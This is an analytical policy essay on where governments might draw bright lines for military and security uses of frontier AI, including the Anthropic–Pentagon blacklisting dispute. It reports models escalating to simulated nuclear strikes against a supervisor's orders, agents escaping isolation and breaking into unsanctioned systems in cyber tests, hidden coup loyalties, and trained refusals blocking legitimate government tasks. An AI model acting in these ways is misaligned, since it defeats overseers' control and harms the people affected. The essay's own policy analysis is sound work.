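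Better sensors would also leave most alarms false. Suppose the chance of a real attack is one in a thousand each year, and a warning system would detect any attack but also gives a false alarm once every ten years. Over a thousand years, it would average one true alarm and 100 false ones. If AI removed 90% of the false alarms, ten of the remaining eleven alarms would still be false. These numbers are invented, and a real attack is more likely during a crisis, but the chance of attack would have to be much higher before officers should believe an alarm without other evidence. Officers who saw a false alarm only once a century would also get less practice at questioning alarms.

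Schwartz and Horowitz worry that the next person in Petrov's position may simply trust the computer. In the drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, most people changed their answer after a robot disagreed at random, which suggests this fear is realistic. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, makes a similar point about keeping a human in the loop in general. A person who can refuse to launch gives little protection if everything they know about the attack comes from a model that is wrong.

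Supporters of using AI in warning systems reply that it would give leaders more time. If a model assessed the signals three minutes sooner, a president with six minutes to decide would have nine. But RSIS warns that fast output can also shorten the time for deliberation and diplomacy. Either could happen, depending on the procedure. The president gains three minutes if the deadline stays the same, but gains nothing if commanders come to expect a faster decision because the assessment was fast. In that case, there is also less time to correct a mistaken assessment.

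### War games with language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, as leaders of simulated nations that could negotiate, trade, invade or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly. Nuclear use was rare but occurred with most of them. Those models are now obsolete, but Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer ones in 2025. Some of the newer models launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning did not solve the problem.

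*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed recent experiment. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war.

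At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one threatened a strategic strike, an attack on the enemy's homeland. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of the games against a copy of itself, so Payne's percentages for the models correspond to the following numbers.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike or went further | Reached full nuclear war |
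|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 |

Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war on the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it in two games, both times by accident. Payne had programmed the game to occasionally replace a player's action with a more aggressive one, to imitate technical failures and unauthorised acts, and only the affected player knew when this happened. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider campaign of nuclear strikes in the other. No model picked any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

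GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in about one in six of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This is probably the most important result for nuclear command, where the flight time of a missile sets a deadline. A developer who tests a model only in scenarios without deadlines could wrongly conclude that it would be cautious in a crisis.

The rates are weak evidence of what a model would tell a real president. The states were fictional, the game rewarded taking territory, and some prompts described a leader as unpredictable or warned that an opportunity might not return, so a model that played to win may have been following its instructions. Payne had no human players for comparison. Each deadline came with its own scenario, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. The models were also playing leaders, while a more plausible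 military use is to advise one. Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

The setup of a war game can also change the result considerably. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter added two simple, non-technical interventions to an earlier war game and substantially reduced escalation. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature. Their result weakens the claim that language models are inherently aggressive. But if small changes in wording can reduce escalation, other small changes can presumably increase it, and an officer in a crisis will not have time to find out which effect a prompt has.

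### How far the line should reach

A ban on all AI in warning and advice would be too broad. Early warning systems are already partly automated, so officials would have to argue over which programs count as AI. The ban would also rule out software that detects broken sensors, which could prevent false alarms. But if the line covered only the launch decision, a president could follow a model's recommendation at every step without crossing it.

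Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into "operational safeguards". One such safeguard would forbid a model from recommending a nuclear strike or choosing its targets. People who disagree about the policy could usually agree on whether a model had done either. The rule is weak because a description, such as "attack confirmed, 97 per cent", can push a president to respond as forcefully as a recommendation would.

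A second rule could therefore require officers to confirm an attack with two different kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radar, before they report it to the president as real. Data from at least one of the sensors would have to reach the officers without passing through any AI model. American warning officers already look for this kind of confirmation. Radar detects a missile some minutes after a satellite does, so the rule would delay the report, but a country with missile submarines at sea could wait and still retaliate.

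The line could go further and exclude frontier models from warning and nuclear advice altogether. Specialised software can distinguish missiles from satellites and birds, and engineers can test it on thousands of recorded launches. The main loss would be a frontier model's ability to read intelligence reports alongside the sensor data. That ability might be valuable in a crisis, but errors in this kind of analysis would also be the hardest to detect in a few minutes.

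Such an exclusion would work only if officers could tell which reports came from a model. The 2024 framework's labelling rule, which covered only reports based solely on AI output, has lapsed. If the Pentagon connects its nuclear and conventional networks as planned, it will need a stricter rule that requires a label on any summary a model has written, even when an analyst has edited it.

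## Repression, automated judgments on people, and other candidates

Hardly any officials will ever take part in a decision to use nuclear weapons, but thousands decide every day whom to detain, deport or put on a watch list. Each mistake harms fewer people than a mistaken use of nuclear weapons would, and an agency can correct some of these mistakes. It can lift a travel ban and apologise, but it can't undo the deportation of an asylum seeker after police in the destination country have killed him.

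### When an official signs what a model decided

OpenAI gives "social credit" as an example of a high-stakes automated decision, but the term is hard to define. China has no single national score for its citizens. It does have blacklists, and the best known, run by the Supreme People's Court, stops people who ignore court judgments from buying plane and high-speed rail tickets. The American no-fly list also keeps people off planes. A ban on scores would allow both lists, while a ban on lists that restrict travel would forbid both. The EU's AI Act has a more useful test, which is whether people are treated worse for their social behaviour in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. A debtor who can't board a train probably meets that test, but a man barred from flying because he planned to bomb a plane does not.

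The principles OpenAI announced in July in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) include a fuller definition. OpenAI refuses to support systems that "make or automatically trigger" decisions directly affecting an identifiable person's rights, liberty, safety, legal status or access to essential services. One example is an automated finding that someone meets the legal standard for arrest.

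This limit is clear enough for decisions that no person signs. Watch lists are harder, because a listing that only leads to a luggage search may not affect anyone's liberty "directly", while a no-fly listing surely does. When an official signs the decision, the principles call for "appropriate" human judgment that is "meaningful in practice, not merely formal". In a reply to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) similarly described its older policies for commercial users as banning the automation of such decisions without "appropriate human review". The limit is therefore a bright line only for unsigned decisions, and most disputes will be about signed ones, where it is a standard.

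American immigration detention shows that an official's formal approval can be a weak safeguard. Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses software that recommends whether to detain or release the people it arrests, and in 2017 the agency removed the recommendation to release. Officers could still override the software. According to a lawsuit that the New York Civil Liberties Union filed in 2020, the New York office released about 47 per cent of people rated low-risk before the change and 3 per cent afterwards. The agency's policy became harsher at the same time, so the software may not have caused the fall, but an officer was formally responsible for each detention. That software only calculated a score, whereas a frontier model could also write a persuasive justification for each recommendation, which would make it even easier for officers to approve.

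Lawyers have tried several ways to describe a decision that a machine has effectively made, even if a person signs it. The 2024 White House framework banned final immigration decisions by AI, but any human signature would have satisfied the ban. Its list of high-impact uses had a broader test, whether AI "significantly influences" the outcome, but influence is a matter of degree. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German credit agency's automated score was itself a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The agency therefore can't argue that only the lender made a decision, though a court still has to decide what "strongly" means.

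It is easier to specify what the official must do. A rule could require a named officer to open the underlying evidence, write reasons specific to that person's case, and never approve files in batches. An auditor could find batch approvals and copied reasons in the system's logs. The officer might still defer to the model, as many people did in the experiments on automation bias. But people who disagree about immigration policy could at least agree on whether the officer had followed the rule.

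### Repression and hidden purposes

Most bans on political repression depend on why an official acts. The 2024 framework's rule on tracking people for their speech depended on "intent or purpose", and OpenAI's July principles rule out retaliation for the lawful exercise of rights. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, went further by also ruling out persecution and "eroding participation in civic processes" (OpenAI, 2025).

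Officials seldom admit to repression, and may not see their actions that way. In 1963 Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved FBI wiretaps on Martin Luther King Jr. The official justification was security, because one of King's advisers allegedly had communist ties. The bureau later bugged King's hotel rooms and sent him a recording with a letter that seemed to urge suicide.

Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media for apparent support of Hamas, so that officials could cancel those students' visas. The administration presented this as counter-terrorism. That September, after a trial, a federal judge in Boston found that officials had targeted noncitizens for pro-Palestinian speech protected by the Constitution. The judge ruled on the deportation policy as a whole, not on the software.

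Courts can infer a hidden purpose from a pattern. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the Supreme Court noted that San Francisco had refused about 200 Chinese applicants permission to run laundries and granted it to all but one of about 80 others. The judges could see every application, but a model usually handles one request at a time, and a request for the home addresses of 40 people looks the same whether they are witnesses or dissidents. A model therefore can't use a line based on purpose to decide what to refuse, although a court may be able to apply one years later.

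An alternative is to forbid an act that is hard to explain innocently. A rule could bar a model from compiling lists of people inside the country by religion, political opinion or attendance at lawful protests, unless a judge has approved the search. Police could still estimate the size of a crowd to plan road closures, and diplomats could still chart the factions in a foreign parliament. But the rule could delay urgent investigations. Detectives who suspect that an unknown member of a small sect is building a bomb would need a judge's approval before asking a model who belongs to it.

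Another of OpenAI's July limits is already close to a bright line. It forbids using the models to "fabricate, manipulate, or falsely substantiate evidence" in domestic surveillance. The limit would rarely obstruct honest police work, since even an undercover officer's false passport is meant to deceive a suspect rather than a court. By contrast, a directive from the Department of Homeland Security, as CDO Magazine summarised it, forbade "unlawful or improper large-scale monitoring". The word "improper" covers some lawful monitoring, but each official can interpret it differently.

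Censorship is the hardest of these to define. The Biden administration pressed social media companies to remove posts about vaccines and elections. Its officials said they were fighting misinformation, while Republicans called it censorship. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, without deciding whether the officials had gone too far. NSPM-11's ban on using AI to "censor free speech" relies on a word whose meaning the two parties dispute. A narrower ban could cover orders to remove lawful speech but not requests, although a request from a powerful regulator can feel much like an order.

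### Helping a faction take power

Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out, but the troops never did so. Lawmakers voted to end martial law within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, it said the vote had been possible because citizens resisted and soldiers and police acted passively.

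*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this check, because a leader would no longer need the consent of soldiers and officials if AI systems did their work. The paper describes three ways this could happen. Developers could make AI systems openly loyal to a head of state. Somebody could build in a secret loyalty that stays dormant until the right moment. Or a small group could gain exclusive access to a model much better than any other at planning, persuasion and hacking.

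*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that security forces restrain governments even when there is no coup. A government can't do too much harm to the people its soldiers come from, because the soldiers might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) imagines a coup that starts inside an AI company, where an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the next model. Limits on how agencies may use AI would not stop a coup of this kind.

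No army can yet replace its soldiers with AI, so this argument is about the future. The harm would be about as grave as political harm can be, because people who control the courts, the army and the vote count can block every ordinary way of removing them from power.

A ban also needs a definition of what it forbids. Political scientists often use one by Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, who define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes the definition as useful because it makes clear which events count, but notes that democracies now erode more often through leaders enlarging their own power than through coups. Yoon was the sitting executive, so his sending troops to the Assembly was not a coup by this definition. A ban that used it would not cover leaders who enlarge their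 own power.

A broader ban on "unlawful" seizures of power must account for disputes about what the law requires. In 2009 Honduran soldiers seized President Manuel Zelaya and flew him to Costa Rica. The country's Supreme Court had ordered his arrest, but the UN General Assembly condemned his removal as a coup. A model asked to help plan the arrest would have had a genuine court order to consider. But the order did not authorise exile, so a model could have helped with the arrest and refused to help with the flight.

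### The danger of a model that judges orders

Davidson and his co-authors want AI systems to follow the law and refuse to assist a coup. One objection is that an army can't rely on a weapon or planning tool that may refuse orders it judges illegitimate. An enemy could forge news that the president has been deposed, and every copy of the model might stop work at once, whereas human officers would call one another and argue. The company that trained the model would also have a say in who counts as the lawful government, though nobody elected it. And a model trained to assess whether its commanders deserve obedience might get it wrong and act on the mistake.

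The White House memorandum mostly supports this side. It requires AI to be "steerable" and defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue given objectives. But it also defines the chain of command as serving a "lawful objective", so refusing to help with a plainly illegal order arguably respects the chain of command. The memorandum doesn't settle who decides what is lawful.

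The Pentagon has shown interest in models that refuse less. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a request for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", found in papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. OpenAI says that it rejected the phrase and that the signed contract does not include it. A Chinese summary of the story, 凤凰网科技's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI* (2026), reports that a Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The Pentagon says no current contract contains the phrase. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reports that Google and xAI had earlier removed some restrictions from their models, while OpenAI kept its standard ones.

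There are ordinary reasons to want a model's refusals removed. For example, a model that won't discuss explosives is of little use to a bomb disposal team. Asking for this is not evidence that anyone is planning a coup. But a developer who trains away refusals indiscriminately may also remove the few that would matter in a coup.

The objection is much weaker against a model that only refuses. A soldier can refuse to arrest lawmakers without arresting the general who gave the order. Likewise, a model could tell the user that it won't help, without sabotaging anything or giving orders of its own. If it refuses because it was deceived, people can still do the job by hand, as long as the army still has enough of them. So as armies automate, both the danger of a mistaken refusal and the value of the protection that refusals offer will grow.

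Armies can also reduce the risk without relying on a model's judgment. They could require two officials who answer to different superiors to approve any change to a military model's instructions or refusals. An auditor could check compliance from records, and the rule would make it harder for one commander to use the whole system for personal ends.

### Cyber operations by AI agents

An AI agent breaking into a network may take thousands of small actions, such as scanning a port or trying a password. A ban on attacks "without approval of each step" fails the test of clarity because nobody can say what counts as a step. The ban would make any agent too slow to be useful if every command counted, and it would add little if the whole operation counted as one step.

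In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations. The model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from scouting a target to breaking in. This case suggests that an agency could feasibly require human approval at the same few points.

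Agents may go beyond what a person approved. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that models in its internal cyber tests escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to target it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real systems and people in ten test runs. These cases show that a list of approved targets needs technical barriers to enforce it, but we can't infer from them how often a deployed agent would stray, because OpenAI was running its models with reduced safeguards.

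Human approval doesn't make an attack safe either. In 2017 Russian military hackers chose to release NotPetya, malicious software aimed at Ukraine. Because it spread by itself and its makers had no way to call it back, it reached computers around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by the White House's estimate. The 2024 framework treated malicious software that lets AI rewrite code or spread without human oversight as dangerous for this reason, but it required safeguards instead of a ban.

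A line between attack and defence would not help much. In 2021 the FBI, with a court's permission, entered hundreds of private computers to delete a backdoor that hackers had left, an intrusion meant to protect the owners. The same search for weaknesses can serve an attacker or a defender, and contract language published by The Intercept (2026) says only that the Pentagon hopes to refine frontier models with four companies for "cybersecurity", among other fields. OpenAI rejects the distinction in its July principles and does not exclude offensive operations. That is hard to reconcile with its Model Spec of October 2025, which said its models should never help to create cyber weapons.

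### Biological and chemical weapons

A pathogen that spreads between people could kill millions, and nobody could take it back once it was released. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing or keeping biological weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does the same for chemical weapons. Almost every state has joined both. A limit on using AI to make these weapons would therefore not stop most governments from doing anything they claim a right to do.

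The treaties draw less clear lines than their reputation suggests, because what they prohibit also depends on purpose. Laboratories may keep dangerous germs in amounts they can justify for medical or protective work. In 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to learn how well it would work. Officials called the project defensive, while some arms control experts thought it broke the Biological Weapons Convention. If a model had been asked to help with the same design, the request alone would have given it little basis for judging which side was right.

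Too broad a ban would also hurt defenders. OpenAI gives selected American and allied agencies access to GPT-Rosalind, a biological research model, for public health and biodefence. To improve a vaccine, those agencies need to know how a pathogen evades it. The 2024 framework relied on safeguards rather than a ban for some of this work, including the design and testing of sensitive biological materials that someone could unintentionally turn into weapons.

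Timing is the main reason to put the limit in the model itself. In the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined, prohibitions address what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so enforcement comes only after harm has occurred. That delay may be tolerable for a wrongful watch-list entry, which a court can strike out, but acting after an epidemic has started would be far too late.

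### Which of these could be bright lines

Each of these candidates includes a narrower act that a government could forbid outright, but none works as a bright line in its broadest form.

| Candidate | Act to forbid | Left to a standard |
|---|---|---|
| Automated judgments | Detaining, deporting or barring a person from travel before a named official writes reasons for that case | How much weight the official gives the model |
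| Repression | Fabricating evidence; listing residents by belief or lawful protest without a judge's approval | Other monitoring of political violence; requests to remove posts |
| Seizing power | Planning force to stop a legislature, court or election body from doing its work; falsifying a vote count | Disputed uses of emergency powers |
| Cyber operations | Releasing AI-directed attack software that can spread beyond approved networks | Approvals within those networks |
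| Biological and chemical weapons | Designing or making an agent for use as a weapon; making a pathogen deadlier without outside review | Other protective research |

Biological and chemical weapons are the strongest candidate for a bright line. The harm is irreversible, and treaties already ban these weapons. The best argument against a bright line is that a country must understand a weapon to defend against it, and a secret defence laboratory may be unable to admit outside reviewers. But scientists with security clearance from another agency could review the work, so secrecy alone is a poor reason to forgo outside review.

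The rule on automated judgments is nearly as clear and much easier to audit. Officials can object that it would slow decisions people want quickly, such as grants of asylum, so it should apply only to decisions against a person. Its supporters have to accept that an official can write reasons for a decision without thinking much about it.

The argument for a bright line on repression and seizures of power is that the people applying a more flexible standard would be the same people it needs to restrain. A president who wants to arrest opponents will judge the arrests appropriate. The argument against it is that a careful government could get around a fixed list of banned acts by doing something just outside it, while a broad term such as "persecution" would at least let a court respond. Governments could use both, writing the specific bans into models and contracts and leaving judges to apply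 the broad term.

Cyber operations should be governed by a standard rather than a bright line. Defenders may have only seconds to answer an attack, the technology changes every few months, and an army that waits for approvals could lose to one that doesn't. These reasons don't apply to self-spreading software, because defenders don't need weapons that their own side can't stop.

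## Whether a supplier may set limits beyond the law

Anthropic and the Pentagon agree that the Pentagon may buy models elsewhere if it dislikes a supplier's terms. They disagree about whether a supplier should ask for limits that go beyond the law, and whether the government may penalise a company that insists on them. Two federal courts have given different answers about whether such penalties are allowed.

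### From contract to blacklist

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public record of the dispute. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for military work were looser than its commercial ones. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

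In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions. From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, so an exception for Anthropic would have broken a department-wide rule.

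Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the government direct private industry to meet defence needs. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because one implies that the company is a danger to national security and the other implies that it is essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

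About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer soon gave Pentagon offices 180 days to remove Claude.

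Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under one of the two laws. In San Francisco, Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March blocking the president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and one of the designations. The government appealed, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company mattered less than keeping courts out of military purchasing during a war.

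Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It complained that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). As of early December, there was no public report of a decision on the petition or of a settlement.

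*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September, while the case was still in court, the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to move the rest that month. Lin's orders never required the Pentagon to use Claude, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not restore the contract.

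### How the two courts could disagree

| Question | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | Section 3252 of the defence code, passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does it take a bad motive? | Yes, such as an intent to sabotage | No |
| Did the Pentagon punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted on the refusal of a contract term |
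| When was notice due? | Before the designation | Afterwards was soon enough |
| Outcome | Struck down the designation and the wider bans | Upheld the designation |

The different definitions explain much of the split. Congress passed the 2010 law because it feared that foreign attackers would hide malicious code in military equipment. Lin held that the law covers covert acts and hacks, not a company's public stand on contract terms. The 2018 law is broader. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority read it to cover the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant. It also said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

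Lin was also judging harsher measures, including the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order. The D.C. Circuit had to decide only whether the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. For now, the Pentagon can, but contractors may still use Claude for other customers.

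The findings on retaliation are harder to reconcile, because both designations rested largely on the same four-page memo by Michael. In a passage Lin quotes in her order, he complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic had kept the same two restrictions for about two years, and Lin found no sign that anyone called them a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. She concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. At a hearing, she asked whether the government could cancel a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

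The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused the clause. The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that the refusal was the cause, not Anthropic's support for AI regulation. That answers the theory that the Pentagon retaliated over regulation, but in his memo Michael complained about publicity over the negotiations, not about regulation. Lin's explanation fits the memo better. No other supplier is known to have refused in private, so we can only guess whether the Pentagon would have blacklisted one that did.

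### The case for all lawful purposes

The Pentagon's argument runs as follows.

1. The president and the officials he appoints answer to voters, Congress and the courts for how the country uses force.
2. A supplier answers to its owners and customers, who bear none of the blame if a battle is lost.
3. A model with extra restrictions could fail during an operation.
4. The law alone should therefore limit what the military does with a model it buys.

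Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, accepted the first premise when he held that the president and the defence secretary must balance the competing risks. Hegseth put the second more bluntly, accusing Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026) argues the case more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects when a supplier sells the military a model, the military comes to depend on it, and the supplier then reserves control over lawful uses.

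On the third premise, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". The court had some evidence for this. Stanciuc's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In the one such incident that Lin describes, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

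This premise confuses contractual limits with the refusals developers train into a model. A trained refusal can interrupt an operation, but a contract term can't. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two limits on the military version. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, alter a deployed model or switch it off. Even if the Pentagon signed an "all lawful uses" clause with a supplier that objected to nothing, the model might still refuse a legitimate order because of its training. The clause would therefore not remove the danger Katsas described, though that danger is a good reason to test models thoroughly and to ask for versions that refuse less.

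The majority answered that the Pentagon will need newer versions of Claude, since it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", and Anthropic trains every one of them. A company that objects to a use has a motive to train the next version to resist it. The Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it, but testers could miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, calling the technology "a fundamental black box". She is right, but the government conceded before Lin that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other companies' models, so the remaining question is whether the Pentagon trusts Anthropic.

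Michael gave two reasons for distrusting Anthropic. One was the Anthropic executive's question about the raid on Venezuela, which made him wonder whether the company might stop its software from working. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the use of its software in the raid. The other reason was a meeting on 4 December 2025. Michael says Anthropic's leaders proposed there that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits.

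If Michael's account is accurate, the second complaint is serious. An officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company to answer the phone, and a company that grants exceptions during an operation is helping to run it. But this is an argument against exceptions, not against limits, because an officer who knows months in advance that Claude will never be available for a task can prepare another tool.

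### What a seller may refuse

The government can have the final say over force without a claim on every company's product. If the two sides can't agree, they can stop working together, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Companies have refused lawful government uses before. In 2016 Pfizer restricted sales of its drugs to prevent their use in lethal injections, which were legal in many American states. The states looked for other drugs and methods without anyone calling Pfizer a threat to national security.

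The threat to use the Defense Production Act was a more direct attack on this freedom than the blacklisting. The Act lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers'. It is much less clear that the government could use the Act to force a company to supply a product on terms the company has rejected, and Hegseth never tested this.

A right to refuse also means little if using it ruins the company. Anthropic stood to lose a contract worth at most $200 million, but by its own estimate the government's measures together would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times as much. That estimate includes the effect of Hegseth's order to contractors, which Lin struck down. The surviving designation should cost less, but it could still discourage a smaller company that earns most of its money from defence from refusing.

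Anthropic's second reply is that the law lags behind the technology, an argument it also makes about purchased data. Under an "all lawful purposes" clause, each improvement in the models gives officials new powers that no legislature has debated.

This argument works less well for weapons. Anthropic's objection there is that Claude is not reliable enough, which is a maker's judgment about its own product, like an aircraft manufacturer's limit on how much a plane can carry. The manufacturer usually knows that limit best, but an air force may decide in an emergency to overload the plane and accept the risk. On surveillance, Anthropic has no special knowledge of what Americans' privacy is worth, though it does know what its model can find in their records, which legislators may not.

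What counts as "lawful" also depends on who interprets the law. From 2006 a secret court accepted the government's view that a counter-terrorism law allowed the National Security Agency to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. The public found out in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents, and in 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held that the law had never authorised the programme. A supplier that had agreed to all lawful purposes would have had no grounds to object during those years, because any official it asked would have said the programme was legal. A contractual ban on mass surveillance would have given it grounds, but only if it had known what the agency was doing.

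In her D.C. Circuit dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a narrower argument about the word "manipulate" in the 2018 law. The law lists it alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and lawyers often read a general word in light of the words around it. She concluded that manipulation must involve deception and subversion, and that the law therefore does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. At the hearing in May, she had said that she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

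The majority can fairly answer that an operation fails just as badly when the supplier meant well, but its reading seems to have no obvious limit. A drone maker whose software prevents flights near airports has also designed a product to deny a function. Henderson warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Such a company might keep its doubts to itself, and the Pentagon would be worse off because it can plan around a restriction only if it knows about it.

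### A veto for a handful of companies

A buyer loses little when one seller refuses if it can go elsewhere, but only a few companies make frontier models. If all of them adopted the same limit, they would have decided a question of defence policy without anyone voting on it. In 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink, his satellite internet service, near Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet. Ukraine had no comparable network, so one businessman in effect decided whether an ally's attack could go ahead.

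Musk made a decision about a single operation, whereas Anthropic had published its limits beforehand and said it had never objected to particular operations. Anthropic's position is therefore easier to plan around, but the company is no more accountable than Musk.

In practice Anthropic had no veto. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon "had many other vendors", and the Pentagon moved most of its classified work to them within about seven months. It kept using Claude in the meantime, and a faster switch might have hurt it. The government is also a powerful buyer, and because Hegseth's clause applies to every AI contract, a company that holds out alone loses the business. A veto would be a more realistic fear if one company's model were far ahead of the rest.

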